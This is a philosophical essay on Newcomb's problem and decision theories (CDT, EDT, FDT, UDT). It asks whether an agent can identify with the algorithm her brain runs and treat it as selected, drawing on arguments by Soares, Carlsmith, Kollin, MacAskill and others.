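# Identifying with an Algorithm in Decision Theory: Can the Choice of Algorithm Be Treated as Selected to Fit the World?

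## The question, and the decision theory it needs

Decision theory is the branch of philosophy and mathematics that studies what makes a choice rational. One of its most disputed cases is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) was the first published discussion of it. A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take box B alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in box B if the forecast was one-boxing and left box B empty otherwise. The contents can no longer change. The player knows all of this, and also knows that the predictor gets such forecasts right 99 percent of the time.

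| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the player reasons that her brain is running some algorithm and that the predictor studied that algorithm. Her choice now and the forecast this morning would then be two results of one calculation, and it seems odd to imagine them differing. Several decision theorists think something like this is right, but it leaves open whether she is the algorithm or a person whose brain runs it. If she is the algorithm, may she also treat the algorithm itself as selected to fit the world she is in, which contains such a predictor?

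If the prediction varies with the player's choice, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If she instead holds the contents of box B fixed, with probability *p* that it is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 in expectation, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The disagreement is about which calculation should guide her, not about the arithmetic.

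This conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because the first calculation favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 percent. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, relies on this low threshold to describe versions that people could stage with present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns, and he argues that one should take both boxes in them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one.

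The twin prisoner's dilemma is a companion case without a predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, who must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. They cannot communicate, but they know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. David Lewis had already connected the prisoner's dilemma to Newcomb's problem in *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979). In his version, each prisoner may take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. If he declines, he gains nothing by it, but his partner receives a million in an opaque box. The other prisoner's choice therefore determines whether my opaque box contains the million, as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem.

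### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the theory as one that takes the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal rather than merely evidential. To judge two-boxing, a follower of CDT imagines a world that matches the actual one up to the moment of choice, changes the act, and traces the effects forward. The prediction has already been made, so it stays the same, and she takes both boxes. She defects against her twin for the same reason. The predictor can foresee this, so she usually leaves with $1,000. The standard defence is that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that ending up poorer in such a setting does not count against a rational person. Neal allows one exception. He thinks that near-perfect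 prediction would require simulating the player's thoughts, and a player who cannot tell whether she is the simulated one has a causal reason to take one box.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. The contrast with CDT shows up in a pair of sentences that Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* borrows from the older literature. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because we know that Kennedy died of a gunshot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about how history would have run, and most people doubt it. EDT relies on conditionals of the "didn't" kind, CDT on the "hadn't" kind. News that she had taken one box would make the player nearly certain of a million, so EDT favours one box, and it favours cooperating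 with the twin. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the value an EDT agent puts on one-boxing; their own probabilities give $990,000.)

The smoking lesion problem shows the trouble with choosing an action because it would be good news. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent, on the usual reading, abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't cause cancer in this case.

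Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the fixed function that her decision computes, wherever anything computes it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe the underlying relation as subjunctive dependence, in which several implementations of one mathematical function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's result. An FDT agent thinks her decision is related in this way to her twin's decision and to the output of the predictor's model of her, so she cooperates with the twin and takes one box. Unlike an EDT agent, she also smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision.

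An agent who follows FDT must ask what would follow if a fixed function gave an output that it does not give. A claim about what would be true if a logical or mathematical fact were different is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about logical counterfactuals, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

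### Functions, algorithms and programs

The player spoke of an algorithm, while Yudkowsky and Soares usually write of a function. Sorting a list shows how the two differ.

The sorting function maps the list 4, 1, 3, 2 to 1, 2, 3, 4, and maps every other list to its sorted version. A function is only this pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and merge sort and quicksort are two algorithms for the sorting function. Merge sort cuts the list into halves (4, 1 and 3, 2), sorts each half (1, 4 and 2, 3), and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Quicksort picks one number, say 3, puts the smaller ones before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts each part the same way.

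A program, or source code, is a particular written form of an algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, imagines Ann and Bob writing similar but not identical merge sort programs, and treats the merge sort algorithm as the whole class of such programs. An implementation is a physical process that carries out an algorithm, such as a laptop running Ann's program or a clerk rearranging numbered cards. It need not involve a written program. The essay *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* gives the example of a mechanical adder, for which the question "which part is the software?" has no sensible answer, and puts the brain in the same category.

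These levels are less distinct than the example suggests. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise relation captures when two programs express the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers can use division or repeated subtraction, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. A single process may also implement more than one algorithm. Merge sort can leave open which half to sort first, and *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) treats a version that fixes the order as a refinement. Anything that implements the refined version also implements the looser one, but something can implement the looser version without implementing the refined one. So "the algorithm my brain is running" may not refer to a single algorithm.

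A policy fully specifies what an agent does for each observation she might make. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where box B is transparent too, "take one box if B is full and both if B is empty" is a policy. A policy is a function from observations to acts, so agents with quite different algorithms can share one. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), the agent chooses the policy that looks best from a standpoint before her observations. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, though they don't use it in their examples.

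Of these levels, the argument for one-boxing apparently needs only the function. The predictor might reach her forecast by steps quite unlike the player's, just as two calculators of different design give the same sum. Dai similarly points out that choosing the output of a program S also settles what happens wherever some other program always returns the same output as S. A player who identifies with one particular algorithm is therefore making a more specific claim than the payoffs require.

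### Two claims, and three senses of "selected"

The player's reasoning combines two claims. The first is that I am the algorithm my brain carries out. The second is that I may treat this algorithm as selected from all possible algorithms to fit the world. Different authors provide material for each claim, but no one seems to have defended both together in a single text.

Someone could accept the identification and stop there. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm and work out what it should return. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about identity. Their agent thinks of her decision process as an *implementation* of a mathematical function, and they take no position on what a function is. But they insist that the function is fixed. The agent asks what would happen if this same process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she had used a different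 process.

Those two questions may not be separate. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so a function that returns "two boxes" where the player's returns "one box" is a different function. Supposing a different output can therefore look like supposing a different algorithm, as if the player selects one from several. "Selected" could mean at least three things here. To distinguish them, we can suppose that the predictor scans the player's brain at seven o'clock and she chooses at eight.

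Selection by history means that evolution, learning or a designer produced the algorithm because it did well. Suppose such predictors turn up often in a population where the rich have more children. One-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand, so after enough generations most brains carry out one-boxing algorithms, and the player inherits one. This selection is an ordinary causal process that ended long before seven o'clock. It fitted her algorithm to her ancestors' world, which may or may not resemble hers. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes, since nothing the player does at eight changes her ancestry. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) applies FDT to a setting of this general kind, with a model in which the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both depend on the agent's decision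 function.

In selection by deliberation, the player selects the algorithm herself at eight. She considers candidate algorithms, imagines being each of them, and settles on one that would have led the predictor to fill the box at seven. A related idea is Jessica Taylor's policy-dependent source code, on which supposing a different act means supposing different source code. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version that they call FDT′, in which the agent works out how she would fare if she implemented each of a set of decision functions instead of her own, and copies the best. They doubt that this gains anything. The predictor studied the function that makes this comparison, so the agent must still imagine a forecast that matches something her actual function does not output, which is the logical counterfactual she had hoped to avoid.

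On the discovery view, deciding at eight only reveals to the player which algorithm she is, and so which world she is in. The essay *Decisions are not about changing the world* explicitly takes this view. With a perfect predictor there are two possible worlds, one with a one-boxer who gets the million and one with a two-boxer who does not, and making the choice is what it feels like to learn which of them is actual. The twin prisoner's dilemma likewise has two possible worlds, one worth $1,000,000 and one worth $1,000. The essay claims that seeing decisions this way leads to better ones, and admits the irony. Neal reports a similar view from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the player made her decision before the prediction even if she had never thought about the question, because thinking about it only brings out a view she already latently held. Neal objects that people sometimes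 reconsider a view and come to a quite different one.

Suppose the player takes both boxes and finds box B empty. If "selected" refers to history, she probably chose as she did because her ancestors seldom met predictors, or because she is an unlucky variant. If she was selecting by deliberation, she selected badly, and we can criticise her for it. On the discovery view, she has learned something disappointing about herself that was already true at seven, and it is harder to say what she should have done differently.

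## What it means to say "I am an algorithm"

The player who finds box B empty has learned something disappointing about herself, but "herself" could mean several things. It could mean her body, with the particular brain in this room, or the pattern of her whole mind, including its memories and moods, which another brain could in principle share. It could also mean a much smaller part of that mind, the procedure she uses to decide simple problems, or the function that procedure computes, regardless of the steps it uses. Which meaning we choose affects who else counts as her and whether this morning's forecast was partly her own doing.

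| What "I" refers to | What else is also me | Was the forecast my doing? |
|---|---|---|
| This body | Nothing | No |
| The whole mind as a pattern | Exact copies, while they see the same things | Only if the predictor ran a full copy of me |
| The decision procedure | Anything that runs the same procedure | Yes, if the predictor worked through that procedure |
| The function it computes | Anything that gives the same outputs for the same inputs | Yes, if the predictor computed that function by any route |

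The payoffs in Newcomb's problem seem to depend only on the function the player computes, but it is strange to say that a person is a function. If the function covers only this problem, it amounts to the constant answer "one box". A card with "one box" printed on it arguably computes the same function, yet the player is presumably not the card. Most of the argument has been about the other candidates for what the player is.

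### Copies that move together

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects CDT, thinks a purer version of the twin prisoner's dilemma best shows what is wrong with CDT. Someone copies a deterministic computer program, puts the copy light-years away, and gives both programs identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard. Each program is built to seek money only for itself and can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's. Carlsmith says each program in effect controls what its copy does, although no signal could pass between them in time, and he finds this extremely weird.

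Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2017 FDT paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied to Carlsmith that the weirdness comes from using "you" for a single physical instance. If exact copies of a person are in two rooms and see all the same things, Soares thinks both are her. Someone who knew every physical fact about the rooms would have nothing left to learn about which copy she really is. When she raises her arm, two arms go up. On this account she is in both rooms, so she doesn't have to reach across space to move the second arm.

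Soares supports this with a quantum coin toss. On the many-worlds interpretation, which he takes for granted, a person who looks at the coin becomes two people, one who sees heads and one who sees tails. Before she looks, it makes no sense to ask which of them she is, even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads. Soares guesses that exact copies likewise become different people once they see different things, and that until then no fact distinguishes them.

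This analogy seems weaker than Soares needs. Before the coin toss there is one body with two futures, whereas the copying case already has two bodies, and the disagreement is about whether two bodies can be one person. A physicalist can agree that the copies' thoughts are indistinguishable and still count two people, as we count two identical coins. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this kind of objection to a related argument. According to that argument, atoms can form a human body in only finitely many ways, so an infinite universe probably contains exact copies of each of us, and each of us is therefore already in many places. DiGiovanni answers that a copy of him is not him, and he doesn't see how to equate the two without already assuming the algorithmic view.

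Soares accepts that the disagreement may be about how to define "you". In that case he would claim only that his account is true of *some* concept, and argue separately that this concept is the best way to extend the ordinary word to cases where a person can exist in several places.

### The part that decides

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the player has no exact copy. The predictor scanned her brain at seven, and by eight she has had an hour of experiences that the predictor knows nothing about. Soares therefore distinguishes the whole person from her decision algorithm, which is much smaller and appears in many more places. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who cannot foresee what the player would draw on a whiteboard but easily foresees that she will take one box. To predict this, Omicron only has to work through the same simple reasoning as the player, without reproducing the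 player's memories. In doing so, Omicron runs the player's decision algorithm.

A believer in "I am an algorithm" might not expect Soares's conclusion that the algorithm controls the past and he, the whole person, does not. He sees himself as a person wrapped around the algorithm. Suppose Ann uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and bets on the answer. Later Bob tests whether 1331 is prime, which includes the same division as one step. It would be a bit odd to say that Bob's calculation caused Ann's bet. Soares finds it similarly odd to say that he filled the box, because the calculation that filled it is only part of his thinking.

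On the account of one of FDT's inventors, a player facing an ordinary predictor contains the algorithm and follows it, so "I am the algorithm" is not strictly true of her.

Carlsmith still feels the magic, because he identifies with his full self. If his decision algorithm also runs in a squid-like person ten light-years away, it will seem to him that he controls something other than himself. Soares answers with the stag hunt, a standard game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Two people on opposite sides of a room may both recognise the game, make the same short calculation and go for the stag. Soares says that the calculation controls both of them and that neither controls the other. They share very little besides this calculation. If each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures matched,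 they would each use personal details that the other lacks, and the pictures would probably differ.

Carlsmith accepts this as a coherent way to talk. He can still imagine feeling in control of a good enough predictor, who will probably hunt whichever animal he hunts, hare or stag, and he suspects that he and Soares would soon be debating words. He is partly right, since Soares grants that you control a predictor who looks at you and copies your answer. Soares only insists on distinguishing a predictor of your simple choices from a predictor of your drawings.

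Carlsmith then asks whether Soares controls the output of his own algorithm. Soares replies that the algorithm controls *him*. He cannot make two-boxing the more valuable option or make his decision theory recommend anything but the most valuable option, so he will take one box even if he tries not to. In his view, people who think they can override their own decision algorithm have misidentified the part of them that decides. But he makes an exception for people who are still wavering between CDT and a theory like FDT. Their personalities and the arguments they have just heard affect the outcome, and for them "my algorithm" and "me" are close to synonyms.

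I think this exception raises a problem for the idea of selecting an algorithm. We might naturally say that the waverer selects hers. But she does so through a large, messy procedure peculiar to her, so a predictor who models only a small, tidy procedure may no longer be modelling what determines her choice. Soares has settled on a tidy procedure that many others could share, and he says he can't now choose against it.

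In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Elias Schmied (2026) raises a different problem for the small procedure. A near-perfect predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless his victim pays him $100. Making the threat has a small downside for him, and he would not have made it if he had expected her to refuse. FDT tells her to refuse. Someone might defend this advice by telling the victim that she *is* the small procedure, which is part of the blackmailer's reasoning even if nobody receives a threat. Schmied replies that she is having the full experience of being threatened. To reach FDT's answer this way, she would have to be completely agnostic about whether that experience is happening, because giving it any weight would push her towards paying.

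A reader of Schmied's essay responded that an agent can be confident of her experience even if her decision rule doesn't use it. This seems to describe FDT fairly, but it doesn't address what the agent is, because the rule only concerns which information to use when deciding.

### The algorithmic view and the physicalist view

The *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger published, contains the most explicit statement of the identification. Several participants worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (OP). Scott Garrabrant of MIRI contrasts an outlook on which "I am an algorithm" with one on which "I am a physical object". He reads the 2017 paper on FDT as a not fully formal attempt to argue for the first, and Bensinger agrees that this was mainly the paper's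 subject.

The paper is less explicit, and Schmied thinks this has confused people. He thinks the identification is a metaphysical claim that most people would not immediately accept, and that its defenders should say so openly. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, commented under the essay that his first post had been open about this, treating the decision maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. Another reader argued that no notable metaphysics is necessary, since a person with ordinary beliefs about what exists could judge an act good when it belongs to the most successful strategy.

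Garrabrant treats the choice between identifying as an algorithm and as a physical object as independent of whether one accepts CDT or EDT and of whether one updates on one's observations. On this view, a physicalist, who identifies as a physical object, can accept EDT. DiGiovanni has asked why so many people are confident that this position is wrong.

Dai adopted the algorithmic view because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. If an agent knows its own source code, S, then "the consequences of my doing X" can mean whatever follows logically from "S outputs X", which is a statement about a definite mathematical object. Dai does not see how to begin if the agent is a physical object instead, because it seems impossible for even a superintelligence to know its own exact physical details.

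Dai thinks the definition might work, but only after people solve various open problems, presumably including that of logical counterfactuals. He also doesn't know how to apply the theory to human beings, because they don't know their own source code. This makes him somewhat suspicious that the algorithmic view is the wrong approach, though he doesn't think the physicalist view helps. The player is in this position too, since she cannot write down S, and people disagree about whether her brain runs one definite algorithm.

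DiGiovanni doubts that ignorance of physical detail is a problem for the physicalist, because "decision" may just be a vague concept that we can reason with anyway. As he describes physicalist EDT, the player asks what to expect given that her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to take one box, and given everything else she knows, including her own reasoning so far. This other knowledge matters in the smoking lesion problem, where an agent who has already noticed her urge to smoke may learn nothing more about the lesion from lighting a cigarette. Philosophers call this response the tickle defence. DiGiovanni also finds it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions we use to represent physical processes with inputs and outputs than that they are basic features of the world.

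DiGiovanni seems to have the stronger argument on this point as far as people are concerned. We can talk sensibly about the consequences of a bridge collapsing without knowing where every atom of the bridge is. But Dai wants a more exact definition, one that an agent with access to its own code could reason from, and the physicalist has less to offer there.

Another reply to DiGiovanni was that the algorithmic view is more general, because algorithms can simulate anything physical and so the physicalist view is a special case. He objected that nobody uses the view to claim only that. When people use it to justify a surprising choice, they claim that it makes sense to regard yourself as an algorithm *over and above* your particular physical instance, which doesn't follow from the fact that algorithms can simulate physics.

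Cooperating with a copy cannot settle the matter either, because a physicalist who accepts EDT also cooperates. Carlsmith's two programs are certain to make the same choice, so each should expect to receive a million if it sends the million, and only a thousand if it takes the thousand. This reasoning doesn't require the two programs to be one agent. Carlsmith uses it against CDT while still identifying with his full self.

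Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes looks like a better test. Once the player sees that box B is full, taking only that box gives her no further good news about its contents, so ordinary EDT takes both. People often appeal to the algorithmic view to justify leaving the thousand behind. But in the *MIRI/OP exchange*, Abram Demski, also of MIRI, distinguishes two versions of that view. An agent might think "I am all my instances" and evaluate an act performed by every one of them, or she might think "I am my policy" and evaluate policies. An agent who only identifies with all her instances may get the original problem right and still be confused by the transparent one, where the predictor responds to what she *would* do on seeing a full box. To justify taking one box there, she also needs to evaluate policies.

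Demski also says it does not really make sense to evaluate different possible algorithms, though this identification might suggest doing so. His reason is that you control your policy but can't change your whole algorithm.

In the same exchange, Beckstead asks how many extra votes for your candidate you should count when you vote, given that some people resemble you without being exact copies. Demski replies that, under EDT, the answer depends on how strongly other people's decisions correlate with yours. He would then ask how much that correlation changes if you set aside some of what you know. Doing so usually increases it a lot. Even so, he thinks that voters swayed by such considerations are a very small group and should mostly act as though they had one vote each.

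A reader suggested a small model of this. Ten people vote for A or B. Either every voter has a 60 percent chance of choosing A or every voter has a 40 percent chance, and the two cases are equally likely. If you treat your own vote as drawn with the same probability as everyone else's, voting for A raises the probability of the first case from 50 to 60 percent. Each of the other nine then has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent chance of choosing A, compared with 48 percent if you vote for B. Choosing A over B therefore goes with 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 more expected votes for A from the other nine.

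Two agents can be correlated in this way to a greater or lesser degree, but apparently they cannot partly be the same algorithm. Sylvester Kollin, who criticised the case for FDT in 2022, thinks that the algorithmic view leads agents to cooperate when they are exactly alike, but that merely similar agents also need evidential reasoning. If so, explaining cooperation in the cases people actually face depends mostly on the physicalist's tools.

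### An agent who identifies with her genes

Kollin's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares compare the payoffs of agents who disagree about what an agent is. He says FDT beats CDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma solely because FDT treats the twin as another instance of the same agent. He compares this to two utilitarians who both want to maximise pleasure and disagree only about which beings are conscious. They will recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference.

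Kollin argues that doing well in a decision problem, judged by the standards of a particular view of what agents are, is no argument for that view. His example is an invented theory, genetic decision theory, whose followers believe that an agent is her genetic material, so identical twins are one agent in two bodies. When such a twin faces the prisoner's dilemma with her sister, she cooperates because she reasons that if she does, her sister will too. By her own standards she does better than a causal decision theorist, but that doesn't show that people are their genes.

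One reader replied that the genetic view is objectively wrong, and that we can check this by looking at identical twins, who grow up to make different decisions. On this argument, an agent who treats her twin's choice as her own has made a factual mistake. Another reader described a prisoner's dilemma between twins who have the same genes but different decision theories, in which the twin who follows genetic decision theory cooperates and the other defects.

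The size of the mistake depends on how often the twins agree. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma, the gene-identifier expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting. Suppose twins agree only half the time, whatever she does. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 on average, and defecting is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000. She overestimates cooperating and underestimates defecting by $500,000 each, so she cooperates even though defecting is worth $1,000 more on average.

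Kollin accepts the reply and says it was his point all along. The genetic view fails because it makes false predictions, and we should judge the algorithmic view by the same standard before comparing payoffs. The algorithmic view does well by that standard, because two agents who run the same algorithm on the same inputs do give the same answer, and a theory that ignores this leaves out a fact.

But the test measures only accurate prediction. It can show that the player should expect her psychological twin to match her, and a physicalist can expect that too. The reader who defended the comparison thought that CDT agents in Newcomb's problem falsely believe they have no copies. Kollin answers that a causal decision theorist could know that the predictor's head contains a copy of her and not care, because she has no causal influence over it. She has made no error that observing twins could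 correct. She rejects the step from "it will do what I do" to "it is me", or to "I should choose for both of us", and so far no experiment bears on that step.

### A will instead of an algorithm

A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place, rejects both sides' picture of the agent. An algorithm is a finite piece of code that takes in data when it runs. The boundary between code and data is not firm, since a program that interprets other programs treats some of its data as code. An agent in an open environment never stops receiving data, and any of it may come to function as code. For example, a book she reads this year may change how she decides next year. Saying that she "has an algorithm" means picking out some finite chunk of information and trying to understand a larger process through it, which is not always natural.

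The commenter proposes that an agent's *will* is the set of commitments and decisions she has made so far. It only partly specifies her behaviour, and it grows as she makes more of them. She can still choose freely about anything she has not yet settled, although her body limits how much of her will can take effect. For instance, she may take so long to reach a decision that it is too late to act on it.

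Related comments on the forum apply this kind of thinking to cooperation. To coordinate, two agents need some common knowledge, but they do not need to know each other's algorithms. They can treat the common knowledge as a small decision-maker and let it make certain choices for both of them. This decision-maker resembles the calculation that governs both hunters in Soares's stag hunt, except that it belongs to neither agent individually and covers only what they know about each other.

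In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied also gives commitments a central place, but his aim is to make the surprising recommendations of theories like FDT more palatable by presenting them as something like cooperation with one's past self. Doing so requires no view about what the self is made of.

A growing will gives deliberation a larger role than a fixed algorithm does, because when the player settles on one box at eight o'clock, she adds something that her will did not contain before. But a growing will also makes the predictor's success harder to explain. If the player had never thought about such boxes, her commitments at seven o'clock did not yet include an answer. The predictor must have used facts about her brain that were not yet part of her will to forecast how her will would grow, and those facts look much like an algorithm.

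## Whether a brain runs one definite algorithm

The facts that a predictor reads off the player's brain may look much like an algorithm, but the resemblance doesn't show which algorithm her brain runs. If nothing settles which one it is, she can hardly be that algorithm or regard it as selected from among others. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that nothing settles this, and that FDT's advice is therefore deeply indeterminate.

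### Two calculators

An agent who follows FDT treats a prediction of her choice as depending on that choice, but doesn't treat a smoking lesion that way, so she has to know which things run her algorithm. MacAskill claims that a physical process runs an algorithm only relative to some interpretation of its inputs and outputs, and that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary because nothing in the process makes one correct. If he is right, there is no fact about whether even a predictor who simulates the player in Newcomb's problem has run her algorithm. Under FDT, she should then take one box on one interpretation of the simulation and two boxes on another.

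MacAskill supports the claim about interpretation with two calculators, an ordinary one and one from a foreign country. The foreign one works identically, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none and no sign where ours shows a minus. For 6288 + 1048, ours shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then negates the result, which is a different algorithm. If people there mark positive numbers with the sign instead of negative ones, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there are two physical processes and no deeper fact about whether they "really" run the same algorithm.

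MacAskill's example may not show as much as he wants. Whatever the foreign sign means, both displays depend on the sum of the two numbers, and anyone who sees one display can work out the other. A device that adds and then negates has computed the sum as an intermediate step. Similarly, a simulation that reported the player's choice with the labels swapped would work just as well for a predictor who knew about the swap. MacAskill expects his problem to affect any account of dependence between different algorithms, but he would need another example to show it.

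A case with very few inputs would suit him better. Suppose the player answers ten questions with yes or no, and someone else tosses a coin ten times. After the tosses, we may choose whether heads stands for yes or for no, but the choice must be the same for all ten. The chance that the tosses match all her answers is 2 in 1,024, or 1 in 512. With a single question a match is certain, because we can let whichever side came up stand for her answer. A player who meets Newcomb's problem once gives only one answer, so if we look only at what actually happened, a coin ran her algorithm as well as any predictor did.

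The natural response is to require a closer match, and philosophers have studied when a physical process carries out a computation. MacAskill grants that a good account of this would be FDT's best defence. However, most accounts rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many such mappings exist, so very many processes run very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the player's decision procedure, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently, and that could easily matter more to her than the money in the boxes.

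Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that a successful account must not have this result. But he thinks we need facts about which computations are occurring for reasons besides decision theory. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on what computation is occurring in it, so someone who denies such facts will have trouble saying whether it suffers. This is a problem for anyone who shares his view of the mind, but MacAskill could reject that view. Demski also suggests that claims about what would follow from a different output may be partly subjective, as a Bayesian's prior probabilities are, though he admits that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

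### A predictor who knows only the player's nationality

MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting the player wouldn't involve running her algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor could look up where she comes from. Or it might know how she has acted before, or have painted the transparent box green, her favourite colour, so that she will struggle to leave it behind.

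A follower of FDT finds no dependence here because a Scottish player who imagines returning "two boxes" still imagines that she is Scottish. The predictor therefore still fills box B, and she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares give the similar example of two calculators, in Paris and Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If someone had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

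MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Several readers replied that two-boxing is plainly right against such a predictor. One added that EDT might agree. If an English player knows that the predictor never fills the box for the English, taking one box gives the player no evidence that it is full. Demski distinguishes Newcomb problems that involve only evidence from those that involve the agent's function, and doubts that a follower of FDT should want to one-box in all of them.

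Nationality may not be entirely independent of the player's reasoning, though. Demski imagines that 10 percent of Scots read a fairy tale as children, and that this helps explain why a Scottish player takes two boxes. If the player supposes that her own reasoning comes out differently, perhaps she should suppose the same about the other readers' reasoning. If 45 percent of Scots take one box and the predictor goes by the majority, adding the fairy-tale readers raises the share to 55 percent and changes the forecast. If only 30 percent take one box, adding them raises the share to 40 percent and the forecast stays the same. A proxy can therefore depend somewhat on the player's reasoning, but only through people who reason as the player does.

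MacAskill also imagines a series of cases between a lesion and a predictor. At one end, a physical condition makes people inclined to take one box and causes money to be in it. In the next case, an agent who barely understands what he is doing looks for the condition and puts in the money. Later agents understand more and more. At some point a follower of FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference. One reader replied that good decisions often switch suddenly. For example, if one of two hotels raises its price a cent at a time, at some point you book the other. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, as prices do, but it helps less if each process either runs the player's algorithm or doesn't.

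### How finely to describe the player

The player's brain also fits several descriptions. Suppose someone tells her how often the predictor is right. She recalls anything that bears on whether to believe the figure, corrects it if necessary, works out what each choice would be worth if the forecast tends to match that choice, and takes the better one. A detailed description would include her memories and the order in which she recalls them. A coarser one would include only the steps of correcting, comparing and choosing. The simplest would be a function that pairs each stated accuracy with a choice. Because she has no reason to distrust such figures, the function pairs every stated accuracy above 50.05 percent with taking one box.

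Now add a near-copy of her who has one different memory. Last summer a street performer cheated the near-copy with a trick involving boxes, and since then she has subtracted 15 percentage points from any accuracy that a stranger claims. The predictor, meanwhile, uses a model with only three lines:

1. Read the accuracy that the player has heard.
2. If it is above 90 percent, write "one box".
3. Otherwise, write "two boxes".

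| Stated accuracy | Player | Near-copy | Three-line model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | One box | One box | One box |
| 80 percent | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| 60 percent | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |

On the detailed description, neither the near-copy nor the model runs the player's algorithm. On the coarse description, the near-copy does, because her extra memory is just a different input to the same steps. The model doesn't, because it never compares what the choices are worth. If the player is the function for every stated accuracy, neither of the others computes it, since both choose differently from her when the accuracy is 60 percent. If the function covers only her actual case, where the accuracy is 99 percent, all three compute it.

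Whether the near-copy counts depends on whether a memory belongs to the algorithm or to its input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's equations, the agent varies FDT's output for one particular set of beliefs and observations. The near-copy has different beliefs, so her output is a separate variable even if she follows the same theory. Any connection between the two variables would have to appear in a diagram of what depends on what, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent already has. They say that how to construct one from experience is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Demski is a little more hopeful, and suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers.

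With the three-line model, it is more useful to ask where the lines came from. If the predictor wrote them after studying the player, a different choice at 99 percent would have led to different lines. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's representation to be as simple as notes on scratch paper, and hold that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it. But if the predictor copied the lines from an old textbook, they would have been the same whatever she chose. The player can't learn whether the forecast depends on her just from knowing which algorithm the model runs, because the predictor runs the same program on the same input in both cases.

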